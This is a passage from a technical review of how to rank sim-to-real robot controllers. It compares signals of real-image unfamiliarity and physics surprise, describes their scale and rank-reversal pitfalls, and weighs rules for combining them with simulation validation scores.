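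Measuring the spread of sampled actions requires only one network, if it can produce different actions for the same image. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, explain why variance is a poor measure of this spread. Suppose one controller moves 10 centimetres left in half the samples and 10 centimetres right in the other half, because either way around an obstacle works. A second controller spreads its movements evenly between those extremes and often hits the obstacle. The first has a variance of 100 square centimetres and the second only 33. Entropy measures how many distinct options the samples cover, so it is correctly higher for the second controller. With bins one centimetre wide, it is 0.69 nats for the first and 3.00 for the second.

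Sampling takes computing time. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a related method took 1.45 seconds to draw 256 action sequences at each step. At that rate, testing 60 controllers on 704 photographs would take about 17 hours on one graphics processor. That is tolerable before deployment, but 1.45 seconds per step is too slow for a moving robot.

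Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on a controller's simulated images should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the difference between the original and rebuilt images serves as an anomaly score. But the autoencoder doesn't use the controller, so two controllers trained on the same images would get the same score even if one grasps well and the other doesn't.

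The same difficulty can arise with features from inside the controller. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026) uses features from the vision-language part of a robot model to detect unfamiliar input. That part stays frozen while the rest learns to act. If all the candidates share the frozen part and the same training images, they all get the same score.

| Signal | Needed besides real observations | What it responds to |
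|---|---|---|
| Activation density | Activations from the controller's training simulations | Appearance, and physics only where it changes the recorded observations |
| Ensemble disagreement | At least two trained versions of each candidate | Appearance, where it makes the versions' actions differ |
| Spread of sampled actions | A controller that can produce several actions for one image | Appearance, where it makes the controller less decided; neither appearance nor physics if the controller always gives one action |
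| Reconstruction error | The training images and an autoencoder | Appearance, including details the controller ignores |

None of these signals tests whether a grasp will hold. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues acknowledge that some scenes may look simple but still be hard because of complex contact dynamics. A signal that responds directly to physics has to compare the actual outcome of an action with the expected one, as a dynamics model's prediction error does.

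### Whether two controllers' scores mean the same thing

Each controller's activation-density score comes from a different network and a different mixture. Ranking controllers by these scores wrongly assumes that −300 nats means the same for one network as for another.

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Dividing the input to such a unit by ten divides its output by ten. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) points out that this allows infinitely many sets of weights to produce the same behaviour. For example, if we divide the weights and biases of a 512-unit layer by ten and multiply the next layer's weights by ten, the controller's action for every image stays the same.

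Its activation-density score does change. The activations now occupy a space ten times smaller in each of 512 directions, and the total probability must still be 1, so the density at every point rises by a factor of 10^512. This raises the log-likelihood by 512 ln 10, or about 1,179 nats. A team that scored both versions would conclude that real observations are far more familiar to the second, even though both are the same controller.

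Training with different seeds or learning rates can leave networks with activations of different magnitudes. A 1 percent difference changes the score by 512 ln 1.01, or about 5 nats. Shifting real images by 3.2 standard deviations along one direction would lower their score by the same amount. Leibovich and colleagues rescale all the scores to between 0 and 1 before multiplying them by the validation scores, but this doesn't correct the error, because the error differs from one controller to the next.

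Silent units, which output zero for every simulated image, cause another distortion. Their variance is zero, which would make the density infinite, so software usually adds a small constant to each variance. If the constant is one millionth, each silent unit adds about 7.4 nats more to the log density than an ordinary unit with a standard deviation of 1. A controller with 100 more silent units than its rival gains about 740 nats. But if one of those units outputs 0.01 for a real photograph, the photograph's log density falls by 50 nats. The choice of constant could therefore decide the ranking.

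Signals based on actions avoid the rescaling problem, since rescaling leaves the actions unchanged, but they still aren't automatically comparable between controllers. Soft actor-critic, the training algorithm in the grasping study, rewards a controller for keeping some randomness in its actions, so the spread of those actions depends partly on how large the team made that reward.

### Repairs, and what they leave unsolved

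The simplest repair is to score simulated observations in the same way and subtract that score from the real one. Let c_i be controller i's average log-likelihood on simulated observations that the team did not use to fit the mixture. The corrected score is r_i − c_i. In the example with 512 units, both terms rise by 1,179 nats, so the difference stays the same. The simulated observations have to be new because a mixture fits the data used to fit it better than fresh data. One unrestricted Gaussian in 512 dimensions has 131,328 separate variances and covariances, so it can easily overfit.

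Subtraction corrects for differences in the controllers' baseline scores, but not for differences in how much their scores vary. Suppose two controllers both score 20 nats lower on real images than on simulated ones. If the first controller's log-likelihood normally varies by 40 nats between simulated images, the drop is unremarkable. If the second controller's log-likelihood varies by only 4 nats, the real images are far outside its usual range. Dividing the difference by this normal variation would distinguish the two cases.

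A percentile makes log-likelihoods comparable across controllers without assuming that they follow a particular distribution. For each real photograph, the team calculates the share of held-out simulated images that had a lower log-likelihood. A photograph at the 40th percentile is quite ordinary for that controller, whatever the size of its activations. But if every real photograph is less likely than every simulated image, as may well happen when the simulator's graphics are crude, all the controllers get zero. The percentile then can't distinguish a controller that is slightly outside its usual range from one far outside it.

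Another option is to divide each activation vector by its length before fitting the density. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that this improves anomaly detection in image classifiers, where a common anomaly score depends strongly on the vector's length and misses unfamiliar images whose vectors are short. Dividing by length removes a scale factor common to the whole layer, but each unit in a ReLU network can also have its own scale factor, which this doesn't remove.

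### Unfamiliar images can have high likelihoods

All of these corrections assume that unfamiliar images get lower likelihoods than familiar ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that the opposite can happen. They trained a model to estimate the density of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers from SVHN. The model needed 3.46 bits per dimension to encode new CIFAR-10 photographs but only 2.39 for the house numbers, and fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the log-likelihood was roughly 2,300 nats higher for the house numbers. Two other kinds of density model also gave the house numbers higher likelihoods. A model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10.

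A Gaussian can assign a higher density to an unusual input than to the data it was fitted to. In 512 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each, density is highest at the centre, but a typical sample lies about 22.6 units away, and its log-density is about 256 nats lower. An image whose activations are all close to average would therefore score far above the training data, even though the training data contain hardly anything like it. This matters for domain randomization because a network trained on wildly textured tables and flashing lights may respond to a plain laboratory table with activations close to the average. Nalisnick and colleagues studied models of pixels, not mixtures fitted to a controller's activations, so their results don't show how often this happens in robotics.

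One answer is to penalize unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposes a test that compares new data with the likelihoods the model usually gives. The test detected several of the cases that plain likelihood missed. Applied to controllers, this would mean using the absolute value |r_i − c_i|. But for a controller trained under heavy randomization, a bland real scene may just be easy, and a two-sided test would then penalize the controller unnecessarily.

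Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the problem goes deeper than poorly fitted models. If f is an invertible change of representation, such as a switch from one coordinate system to another, the density changes according to

p_f(X)(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det(∂f/∂x)|.

The determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x. Density rises where f squeezes points together and falls where it spreads them apart. The rescaling by ten squeezes every region equally, so subtraction can cancel its effect, but a nonlinear change squeezes some regions more than others. Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable f can give points almost any densities without losing information about them. They also show that a change of representation can reverse how the typicality test classifies an ordinary point and an anomaly.

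Different controllers in effect represent the same photographs differently, so a difference between two corrected scores may still come from how the networks arrange their activations rather than from how well their training covered the real world. The theorem doesn't cover this case exactly, because it applies to invertible representations and networks discard information.

Le Lan and Dinh suggest dividing the density by a second density fitted to background data. An invertible change of representation multiplies both densities at a given point by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. For controllers, the background data could be the activations that a broad collection of photographs produces in the same layer. The team then has to decide which photographs to include, which amounts to guessing in advance what an anomaly will look like.

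### Feature collapse

A controller that ignores its camera can get an excellent familiarity score. If a network produces the same activations for every image, its activations on real photographs exactly match those on simulated images. Subtracting a simulated baseline then gives a difference of zero, the best possible result under a typicality test. This controller would also fail in simulation, so its validation score would reveal the problem.

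Less extreme cases are harder to spot. A network may give familiar and unfamiliar inputs the same activations, a problem called feature collapse. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that networks trained to tell inputs apart can learn to discard much of their input, because relying on a few convenient cues may work better on the training data. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) gives a small demonstration with two networks that separate two crescents of points. Both are equally accurate, but only one has collapsed features, so accuracy alone can't reveal the problem.

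Suppose every simulated cube in a grasping task is 4 centimetres wide. The task never requires the network to measure the cube, so it may produce the same activations for a 5-centimetre one. If the controller then closes its gripper too early on the larger cube, neither signal will have given any warning, because the simulation contained no such cube and photographs of it produced familiar activations. Xu and colleagues noticed a related problem in their learned anomaly scores, which sometimes depended more on simple facts about the robot, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images.

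The usual remedy is to train the network so that different inputs keep different activations. Formally, for any two observations o and o′,

a‖o − o′‖ ≤ ‖h(o) − h(o′)‖ ≤ b‖o − o′‖,

with a greater than zero. The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper one prevents tiny changes in the image from causing huge changes in the activations. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) follows this approach for image classifiers and fits Gaussians to the resulting features, much as the activation-density score does. As *probly* (2026) describes the method, it limits how far each layer can stretch its input and relies on shortcut connections between layers to preserve differences, which together meet the condition approximately.

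This remedy conflicts with the purpose of domain randomization, which trains a controller to ignore differences in texture and lighting that don't affect the task. Real images can look familiar because the network ignores the colour of the table or because it ignores the width of the cube, but only ignoring the colour helps the controller. Forcing the network to preserve every difference would also make harmless changes look like anomalies. Since the constraint applies during training, a team with 60 finished controllers would have to retrain them all.

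## How well unfamiliarity and surprise alone predict real performance

An uncertainty signal helps a team choose a controller only if controllers with better scores also do better on the robot. Most published tests check something easier. Some take one controller and ask whether its uncertain runs fail more often than its confident ones. Others ask whether one controller's average uncertainty rises in conditions where its success rate falls. Neither test compares controllers, and a signal can pass both perfectly while ranking controllers in the wrong order. Suppose two controllers have these scores on the same robot:

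| Condition | A's uncertainty | A's success | B's uncertainty | B's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual lighting | 4 | 90% | 1 | 60% |
| Dim lighting | 6 | 70% | 2 | 40% |
| New table | 8 | 50% | 3 | 20% |
| Average | 6 | 70% | 2 | 40% |

For each controller, higher uncertainty always goes with lower success. But B has lower average uncertainty than the other controller, and its success rate is 30 points lower. B's network may simply produce smaller numbers, which a correction for scale might fix. B may also grasp badly even in familiar scenes, which no correction to an uncertainty score will reveal.

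### Which run will fail

Much of the recent evidence comes from vision-language-action models, controllers that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The tests in *SentryVLA* (2026), a monitoring method for these models, are typical. They measure the correlation between a run's score and its outcome, and the probability that a failed run scores higher than a successful one.

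Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, show that how well uncertainty predicts performance depends heavily on the model and the task. They ran three models on four simulated tasks, with 500 scenes per task, and calculated eight uncertainty measures, each averaged over the run. Engineers then graded the 908 successful runs as high, medium or low quality. One measure uses the probabilities a model assigns to its own movement commands. When the model π0 picked up objects, a high-quality success had higher uncertainty than a failure only 8 percent of the time, close to the ideal of zero. When π0 stacked one object on another, this happened 80 percent of the time, so choosing the run with lower uncertainty would usually have meant choosing the failure. The measure's correlation with the engineers' grades also changed sign,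 from 0.60 to −0.66.

Another measure treats abrupt changes in the commanded movements as a sign of uncertainty. When the model OpenVLA had to move one object near another, successful runs usually looked more uncertain than failed ones. Valle and colleagues explain that the failing robots often didn't move at all, so their commands looked steady. They suggest requiring some minimum motion before trusting the score. The same flaw would matter when choosing a controller, because one that freezes in unfamiliar scenes could look more certain than one that attempts the task. Valle and colleagues didn't test this, since they compared runs within each model.

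Unfamiliar scenes can also be harmless. In their work on predicting failures at runtime, Römer and colleagues therefore check that a successful run in an unfamiliar scene gets a lower score than a failed run in a familiar one. This is a demanding test for an alarm, but it only compares runs of a single controller.

### Which conditions are hard

Predicting which tasks a controller will find hard is easier than predicting which attempts at a task will fail. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, measured both for SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, on ten simulated household tasks. Their score compares the network's activations z for a new observation with its activations Z for observations from the training demonstrations:

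u(z) = k(z, z) − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z).

Here k measures the similarity between two sets of activations, which is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 with distance. K holds the similarities among the training observations, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant. If there is only one training observation and its similarity to the new observation is 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, ignoring λ. Scores range from close to 0 for an observation that matches the training data to close to 1 for one far from all of it.

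Averaged over each task, this score had a Spearman correlation of −0.77 with success, so harder tasks tended to get higher scores. Disagreement between two networks' velocities, the ensemble signal described earlier, reached −0.75. The number of training demonstrations for each task predicted success at least as well, with a correlation of 0.82. At the first of the two checkpoints that Keller and colleagues tested, seven of the ten tasks had no demonstrations, and the model almost always failed them but succeeded 70 to 88 percent of the time on the other three. A score could therefore predict success well just by separating the tasks that had demonstrations from those that did not. Across all nine scores in the study, those that followed the demonstration count more closely predicted success better, with a Pearson correlation above 0.99 at the first checkpoint and of 0.94 at the second.

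The scores were much worse at telling failures from successes within the same task. For the four best scores, the probability that a failing start was rated more uncertain than a successful one was between 0.54 and 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing. Part of the problem was chance, since 44 percent of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs from the same starting situation. When Keller and colleagues deliberately changed the input, for example by blacking out the wrist camera or rewording the instruction, the probability rose to between 0.75 and 0.79.

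How strongly a score reacted to a change did not reliably indicate how much the change lowered success. Mild image noise raised the wrist-camera scores without lowering success. Some changes that the best score detected almost perfectly lowered success by less than 20 percentage points, while others caused complete failure. Scene changes that it detected only moderately well lowered success by about 40 points. These experiments all used simulation and a single type of model.

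The demonstration count shows why a signal that predicts which tasks are hard may be useless for choosing a controller. Seeds trained under the same randomization settings have the same coverage, so a signal that mainly reflects coverage does little to distinguish them. The same limitation applies to the result in *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty* (2026) that moving objects farther from their usual positions steadily raised a controller's uncertainty and lowered its success.

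### Predicting hard conditions on a real robot

Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tested this kind of prediction on hardware. Predictive red teaming means finding conditions in which a controller will do badly without running it in them. Their method works as follows:

1. Take the first images of recorded episodes and have an image generator edit them, for example to add a person or turn the table blue. A vision-language model discards edits that don't show the requested change.
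2. For each edited image, find the k training images whose activations are most similar, and average the cosine distances to them. (Cosine distance depends on the directions of two activation vectors and ignores their lengths.)
3. Flag the image as anomalous if this average exceeds a threshold.
4. Predict a success rate of 1 minus the share of flagged images.

Majumdar and colleagues set the anomaly threshold so that the share of ordinary images it flags equals the controller's failure rate in real trials under ordinary conditions. Both of their grasping controllers succeeded in about 65 percent of those trials, so the threshold flagged about 35 percent of ordinary images. If 90 percent of images are flagged after an edit, the predicted success rate is 10 percent.

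Each controller ran at least 20 times in each of twelve changed conditions, for more than 500 real trials in total. For a controller that combined motion planning with a learned policy, the predicted and real rankings of the conditions had a Spearman correlation of 0.8, and the predicted success rates were off by 10 percentage points on average. For a purely learned controller, the correlation was 0.7 and the average error was 19 points. Some of this error is noise in the trials, because a success rate of 50 percent measured over 20 runs has a standard error of 11 points. The method correctly predicted that changing the table's height would hurt performance far more than having a person stand nearby. Changing the height cut the first controller's real success rate from about 65 to 10 percent, while the person made almost no difference.

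Majumdar and colleagues also replaced the edited images with real first images from the changed conditions. The correlations were then 0.6 and 0.8, with average errors of 20 and 21 points. They had only about 20 real images per condition, compared with 100 edited ones, so the comparison doesn't show that edited images work better. Neither kind of image can reveal a change that isn't visible, such as an object that is heavier but looks the same.

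The predictions were useful for deciding what data to collect. The team recorded about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predicted performance. Further training the first controller on this data raised its success rates in those conditions two- to sevenfold.

Unfamiliarity and surprise are much less useful for choosing among many controllers. Each correlation is calculated across twelve conditions for a single controller. In ordinary conditions the method can't show which controller is better, because the team has to enter each one's real success rate to set the threshold. Majumdar and colleagues used 30 trials per controller for this. With 60 candidates that would take 1,800 trials, and the team could then rank the controllers by those results alone. The method could still help to choose between controllers with similar ordinary success rates when conditions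 are about to change. It correctly identified the purely learned controller as more vulnerable to blue lighting and a different table height, but that test compared only two controllers. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compares several controllers under changed backgrounds and objects, but it uses success rates predicted by a video model, not anomaly scores.

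### Surprise at what the real robot does next

A direct test of whether a signal can rank controllers comes from Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba (2020), in *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Their transfer metric measures surprise, meaning how badly a model that learned its physics in simulation predicts what a real robot does next. The team trains a second network alongside the controller, on the same simulated data. From the current state s_t and action a_t, and what came before them, this network predicts the change in state, Δs_t = s_{t+1} − s_t. It divides the possible changes into bins and gives each bin a probability. The team then runs it on a fixed set of real trajectories and averages

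−log P(Δs_t | s_t, a_t)

over the recorded steps. If the network gave what actually happened a probability of 0.5, that contributes 0.69. If it gave it a probability of 0.01, that contributes 4.61. A lower metric means less surprise.

This signal is a dynamics model's prediction error, so it can reflect errors in physics that don't show up in photographs. It also avoids one of the scale problems of activation densities, because rescaling the controller's activations doesn't change the physical motion that the second network has to predict.

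However, the metric doesn't measure what the controller would do in the recorded situations. The controller affects the metric only through the simulated experience it generated, which the second network learned from. Zhang and colleagues assume that a controller will do well where this network predicts well. To make this more likely, they gave both networks the same architecture, training settings and data.

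The metric was tested on a Shadow Hand, a robotic hand that had to turn a cube to one target orientation after another until it dropped the cube or completed 50 rotations. The recordings consisted of about 500 real trajectories of 20 to 3,000 steps each. The controllers came from three runs of automatic domain randomization, which widens the range of simulated environments as training progresses. Each controller made 20 attempts on the hand, alternating with the others every five attempts so that the hand's condition would be similar for all of them.

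| Run | Checkpoint | Days of training | Transfer metric | Mean successful rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.74 | 80.7 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.8 | 61.6 | 3.35 |
| 1 | 3 | 5.4 | 59.4 | 3.95 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.3 | 58.6 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 5.5 | 58.8 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 73.7 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 2 | 5.2 | 59.0 | 3.15 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.8 | 63.0 | 2.55 |

Within every run, the metric ranked the checkpoints correctly. In run 3, the metric worsened late in training, from 59.0 to 63.0, and mean rotations fell from 3.15 to 2.55. A team that relied on training time, or on how widely the simulations varied, would have kept the last checkpoint. But the p-value for the drop in rotations is 0.43, so a difference at least this large would appear 43 percent of the time if the two checkpoints were equally good. Of the seven comparisons within runs, only two were statistically significant at the 5 percent level,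 and both involved run 1's first checkpoint, which had trained for less than a day.

Across all eight checkpoints, ranking by the metric has a Spearman correlation of 0.81 with ranking by real performance, compared with 0.48 for ranking by training time. Most of the agreement comes from the weaker checkpoints. Among the five with a metric below 62, the correlation is only 0.2, though their real results are too close to rank reliably. Zhang and colleagues compared the metric with training time and the breadth of randomization, but not with success in simulation, which might also have identified the poorly trained checkpoints.

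### Where the transfer metric fails

Zhang and colleagues also computed the metric for eight older cube-turning controllers that already had results on the hand. They trained a prediction network for each one afterwards, on simulated data from that controller. Some were trained with soft actor-critic (SAC) and others with proximal policy optimization (PPO).

| Algorithm | Transfer metric | Mean successful rotations |
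|---|---|---|
| SAC | 55.4 | 17.3 |
| SAC | 59.4 | 30.7 |
| SAC | 59.5 | 16.5 |
| SAC | 68.5 | 2.6 |
| SAC | 68.8 | 4.4 |
| PPO | 42.3 | 20.4 |
| PPO | 43.6 | 15.7 |
| PPO | 46.3 | 17.2 |

Among the SAC controllers, the Spearman correlation is 0.8, but choosing the lowest metric would not have selected the best controller. The controller with the lowest metric, 55.4, averaged 17.3 rotations, while the best one had a metric of 59.4 and averaged 30.7. The difference of 13.4 rotations is 44 percent of the best controller's performance. Two of the controllers had nearly equal metrics, 59.4 and 59.5, although one achieved almost twice as many rotations as the other.

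The PPO controllers all have lower metrics than the SAC controllers, because Zhang and colleagues used a different prediction architecture for each algorithm. A PPO controller with a metric of 46.3 and a SAC controller with a metric of 55.4 did almost equally well. A team can't rank the two groups together, because it would then choose the PPO controller with 20.4 rotations over the SAC controller with 30.7.

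The same metric value can also accompany different performance in different experiments. The last checkpoint of run 1 had a metric of 59.4 and averaged 3.95 rotations, while the best older SAC controller had the same metric on the same recordings and averaged 30.7. Some of this gap may come from the hardware. Zhang and colleagues ran eight deployments of a single controller that turns a Rubik's cube, using three hands in varying states of wear, and its average ranged from 4.3 to 20.3 rotations. The metric, computed from each deployment's own recordings, ranked the deployments correctly. It also predicted how well one cube-turning controller did across nine simulated environments. These two results show that surprise can identify hard conditions, but each involves a single controller.

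Three Rubik's cube controllers with metric values of 73.6, 68.0 and 67.2 achieved 3.8, 17.8 and 26.8 rotations, respectively. Lower values are better, so the metric ranked them correctly, but a random guess would do so one time in six, and the breadth of randomization gave the same order. The metric also correctly ranked three training methods by the average performance of their controllers, which may help a team decide how to train but not which checkpoint to deploy. Early in training, the metric briefly fell to better values before the controllers had learned much. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an untrained controller hardly moves anything, which makes the next state easy to predict. Similarly, a motionless robot produced low uncertainty in the study by Valle and colleagues.

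In total, the study compared 19 controllers on the real hand, but the groups were too small or too uneven to show how well the metric would choose among dozens of good candidates. The grasping study by Leibovich and colleagues, which also tried ranking by anomaly score alone, had 60 controllers.

### Real recordings with known outcomes

A method that also uses the outcomes of the recorded runs gives better evidence for ranking controllers. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, Rao and colleagues, 2019) considers tasks that end in success or failure. Its method, off-policy classification, applies to controllers that choose the action with the highest value under a function Q(s, a), which estimates how likely the robot is to succeed if it takes action a in state s. The method tests whether those values distinguish good actions from bad ones in runs that another controller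 performed.

Irpan and colleagues call an action feasible if a perfect controller could still succeed after it, and catastrophic if even a perfect controller could not. Let T be the number of steps in a run, ε the average chance per step that the controller makes its first catastrophic mistake, and c the largest chance that bad luck makes success impossible after a feasible action. Then

success rate ≥ 1 − T(ε + c).

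With 10 steps, ε = 0.01 and c = 0, the controller is guaranteed to succeed at least 90 percent of the time. If c rises to 0.05, the guarantee falls to 40 percent.

To estimate ε, the team needs to know which recorded actions were catastrophic, and the outcomes reveal this only in part. Every action in a successful run must have been feasible. In a failed run, one mistake may have spoiled nine good actions, and nobody knows which action was the mistake. The method therefore treats actions from successful runs as good and leaves the rest unlabelled. Its simpler version, SoftOPC, is

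SoftOPC = (average Q over actions in successful runs) − (average Q over all actions),

with each run counting equally. Suppose 40 percent of the recorded runs succeeded. Controller A gives an average value of 0.8 to actions in successful runs and 0.3 to actions in failed ones. Its average over all actions is 0.5, so its score is 0.3. Controller B gives 0.6 and 0.5, for an overall average of 0.54 and a score of 0.06. A ranks higher because its values separate success from failure more clearly.

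Multiplying all of a controller's values by ten multiplies its SoftOPC score by ten but doesn't change its actions. The other version, OPC, avoids this problem by recording only whether each value exceeds a threshold, and by choosing the threshold that gives each controller its best score.

Irpan and colleagues tested 15 controllers that picked objects out of a bin, seven of which had trained only in simulation. The recordings contained 4,000 real grasping attempts, 40 percent of them successful. To measure true performance, the researchers ran 714 real attempts with objects that didn't appear in the recordings. The controllers' success rates ranged from 17 to 91 percent. OPC scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with these rates, and SoftOPC scores had a correlation of 0.94.

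Other scores based on the same value functions did much worse. One, which adds up how much better or worse the recorded actions were than the controller's own choices, had correlations of about 0.8 in simulated grasping but only 0.50 on the real robot. Another, which measures how inconsistent a controller's values are from one step to the next, had a correlation of 0.48 in the wrong direction, meaning that controllers with more inconsistent values tended to grasp better.

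OPC and SoftOPC predict performance less well when outcomes depend more on chance, as the term c in the bound suggests. In a simple simulated decision problem, SoftOPC's correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.18 when the environment replaced 60 percent of the controller's actions with random ones. Irpan and colleagues also acknowledge making a strong assumption that a controller's mistakes on recorded data are representative of those it would make in the situations it gets itself into. These 15 controllers were also easier to rank because their success rates varied widely. Both scores require a value function, which controllers trained only to imitate demonstrations usually lack. For those controllers, the method of Kim and colleagues ranks checkpoints by comparing their predicted actions with the actions in successful recordings.

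The recordings in both methods contain evidence about which actions lead to success. Because photographs without outcomes lack this evidence, a team that uses them has to judge skill from another source, such as the validation score.

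## Rules for merging the two scores

Leibovich and colleagues merge the two scores by multiplication. For controller i, let s_i be the validation score and r_i the average log-likelihood of the real observations, where higher means more familiar. The VSDR algorithm rescales each score so that the lowest in the pool of candidates becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, a step called min-max normalization. It then multiplies the results:

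s_i′ = (s_i − min s) / (max s − min s)

r_i′ = (r_i − min r) / (max r − min r)

VSDR_i = s_i′ · r_i′

Here is the calculation for three new controllers:

| Controller | Validation score | Log-likelihood | s′ | r′ | VSDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | −120 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.70 | −100 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.40 | −140 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B wins, although A does better in simulation. The scores must be normalized because the log-likelihoods are negative. The products of the raw scores are −108 for A, −70 for B and −56 for C, so ranking by these products would put C first even though it is the worst on both measures.

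Leibovich and colleagues multiply the two scores because they want a good controller to excel on both measures. Adding the scores would let a high score on one measure make up for a very low score on the other. For example, a controller with normalized scores of 1.0 and 0.1 has a higher sum than one with 0.5 and 0.5 (1.1 versus 1.0), but a lower product (0.10 versus 0.25).

Multiplication also fits the hypothesis behind domain randomization. Suppose a controller succeeds with probability s in environments that its training covered, and the real world is one of those environments with probability q. Its chance of real success is then at least q·s, since its success rate elsewhere can't be below zero. VSDR also multiplies two scores, but its normalized likelihood isn't the probability that training covered the real world. A's normalized likelihood of 0.5 means only that its log-likelihood is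 halfway between the lowest and highest in the pool.

### Zero scores and changing pools

The controller that scores lowest on either measure always gets zero. This is harmless for C, but it can eliminate a good controller. If three candidates succeed 95, 93 and 90 percent of the time in simulation, the one at 90 percent gets zero even if it has by far the highest likelihood on real images. With only two candidates, VSDR can't choose between them when the two measures rank them differently, because both get zero. This would happen without C, since A would have the lower likelihood and B the lower validation score.

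The result also depends on which other controllers are in the pool. Suppose the team adds a useless controller, D, with a validation score of 0.40 and a log-likelihood of −300. D widens the range of log-likelihoods from 40 nats to 200, which raises A's normalized likelihood from 0.5 to 0.9 and leaves B's at 1. A now wins by 0.90 to 0.60, although nothing about A or B has changed. A team that deleted its failed training runs before scoring could therefore deploy a different controller from a team that kept them.

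The denominators in the formula are the same for every controller, so VSDR ranks controllers by (s_i − min s)(r_i − min r). Adding a controller can therefore change the order of the others only if it sets a new minimum for s or r. In the example, A beats B whenever the lowest log-likelihood in the pool is below −150. As that minimum falls further, the normalized likelihoods of the other controllers all approach 1, and VSDR approaches a ranking by validation score alone. A few silent units can lower a network's log-likelihood by hundreds of nats, as explained earlier, so one such network could almost eliminate the anomaly signal's effect on how the others are ranked.

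Decision analysts call this kind of change rank reversal. *Closing a 17-Year Gap* (2025) defines one type as a change in the final order when someone adds or removes an irrelevant alternative. In an example from *PEJWAK* (2026), which proposes a scoring method for decisions with several criteria, adding an option worse than all the existing ones reversed the order of three pairs. *PEJWAK* also proves that its method preserves the order of every pair if the normalization bounds are fixed in advance. Fixed bounds would prevent rank reversal in VSDR too, because each controller's score would then depend only on its own two measurements.

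Bruch, Gai and Ingber (2022), in *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval*, made a similar change when merging two scores for document search. They replaced the lowest observed score with the lowest possible one, and the best weighting then varied less between datasets. The lowest possible success rate is zero, but a log-likelihood has no lowest possible value, so a team using VSDR would have to choose a floor. Fixing the floor stops D from affecting the result, but the winner still depends on the floor chosen. With a lower bound of zero for the validation score, a floor of −160 nats puts B ahead of A, while a floor of −200 puts A narrowly ahead.

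### Other rules on the same numbers

| Rule | A, B and C | After adding D |
|---|---|---|
| VSDR | B, 0.60 to 0.50 | A, 0.90 to 0.60 |
| Sum of normalized scores | B, 1.6 to 1.5 | A, 1.9 to 1.6 |
| Sum of ranks (lower is better) | A and B tie at 3 | A and B tie at 3 |
| Product with s′ squared | A, 0.50 to 0.36 | A, 0.90 to 0.36 |
| Reject below −130 nats, then rank by validation score | A | A |
| Regression on past controllers (coefficients below) | A, 57% to 55% | A, 57% to 55% |

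When the two scores are added, normalization only determines how much a unit of one counts relative to a unit of the other. Among A, B and C, the validation scores span 50 percentage points and the log-likelihoods span 40 nats, so one point counts as much as 0.8 nats. A's lead of 20 points is then worth 16 nats, less than B's lead of 20 nats. Adding D to the pool makes one point worth 4 nats, so A's lead is worth 80 nats. Bruch and colleagues prove that, for a single pool, switching from min-max normalization to standard deviations from the mean has the same effect as changing the weights.

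Adding ranks ignores the size of each lead. A and B would still tie if A were ahead in simulation by only a hundredth of a point. The result also depends on the other candidates. A newcomer with a validation score of 0.80 and a log-likelihood of −150 would push B into third place in simulation, and A would then win with a rank total of 3 to B's 4. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a benchmark of language models. The study ordered 15 models by their average rank on accuracy, response time and answer length, then added another model. In 44 of 57 subjects, the addition reversed the order of models already in the list.

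No rule that uses only the ranks can fully solve this problem, because of a result in voting theory called Arrow's theorem. The theorem covers rules that combine two or more rankings of at least three candidates into one consistent ranking. If such a rule works for every possible set of rankings and always respects unanimous preferences, it must either follow the same input ranking every time, which here means ignoring the other signal, or let other candidates affect how two candidates are ordered. A sum or product with fixed bounds avoids this dilemma because it uses how far apart the candidates' scores are.

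The weighted product (s′)^w · r′ lets the team choose how much simulation counts. VSDR is the case w = 1. Among A, B and C, A ranks first when w exceeds about 1.36. Adding D lowers that threshold to about 0.21. A controller with a normalized score of zero has a product of zero for any positive w.

Under a threshold rule, extreme unfamiliarity disqualifies a controller, however well it did in simulation. With a threshold of −130 nats, A and B pass and A wins. At −110, only B passes. D makes no difference in either case. However, with the −130 threshold, a controller at −129 passes and one at −131 fails, while the much larger gap between −129 and −100 has no effect.

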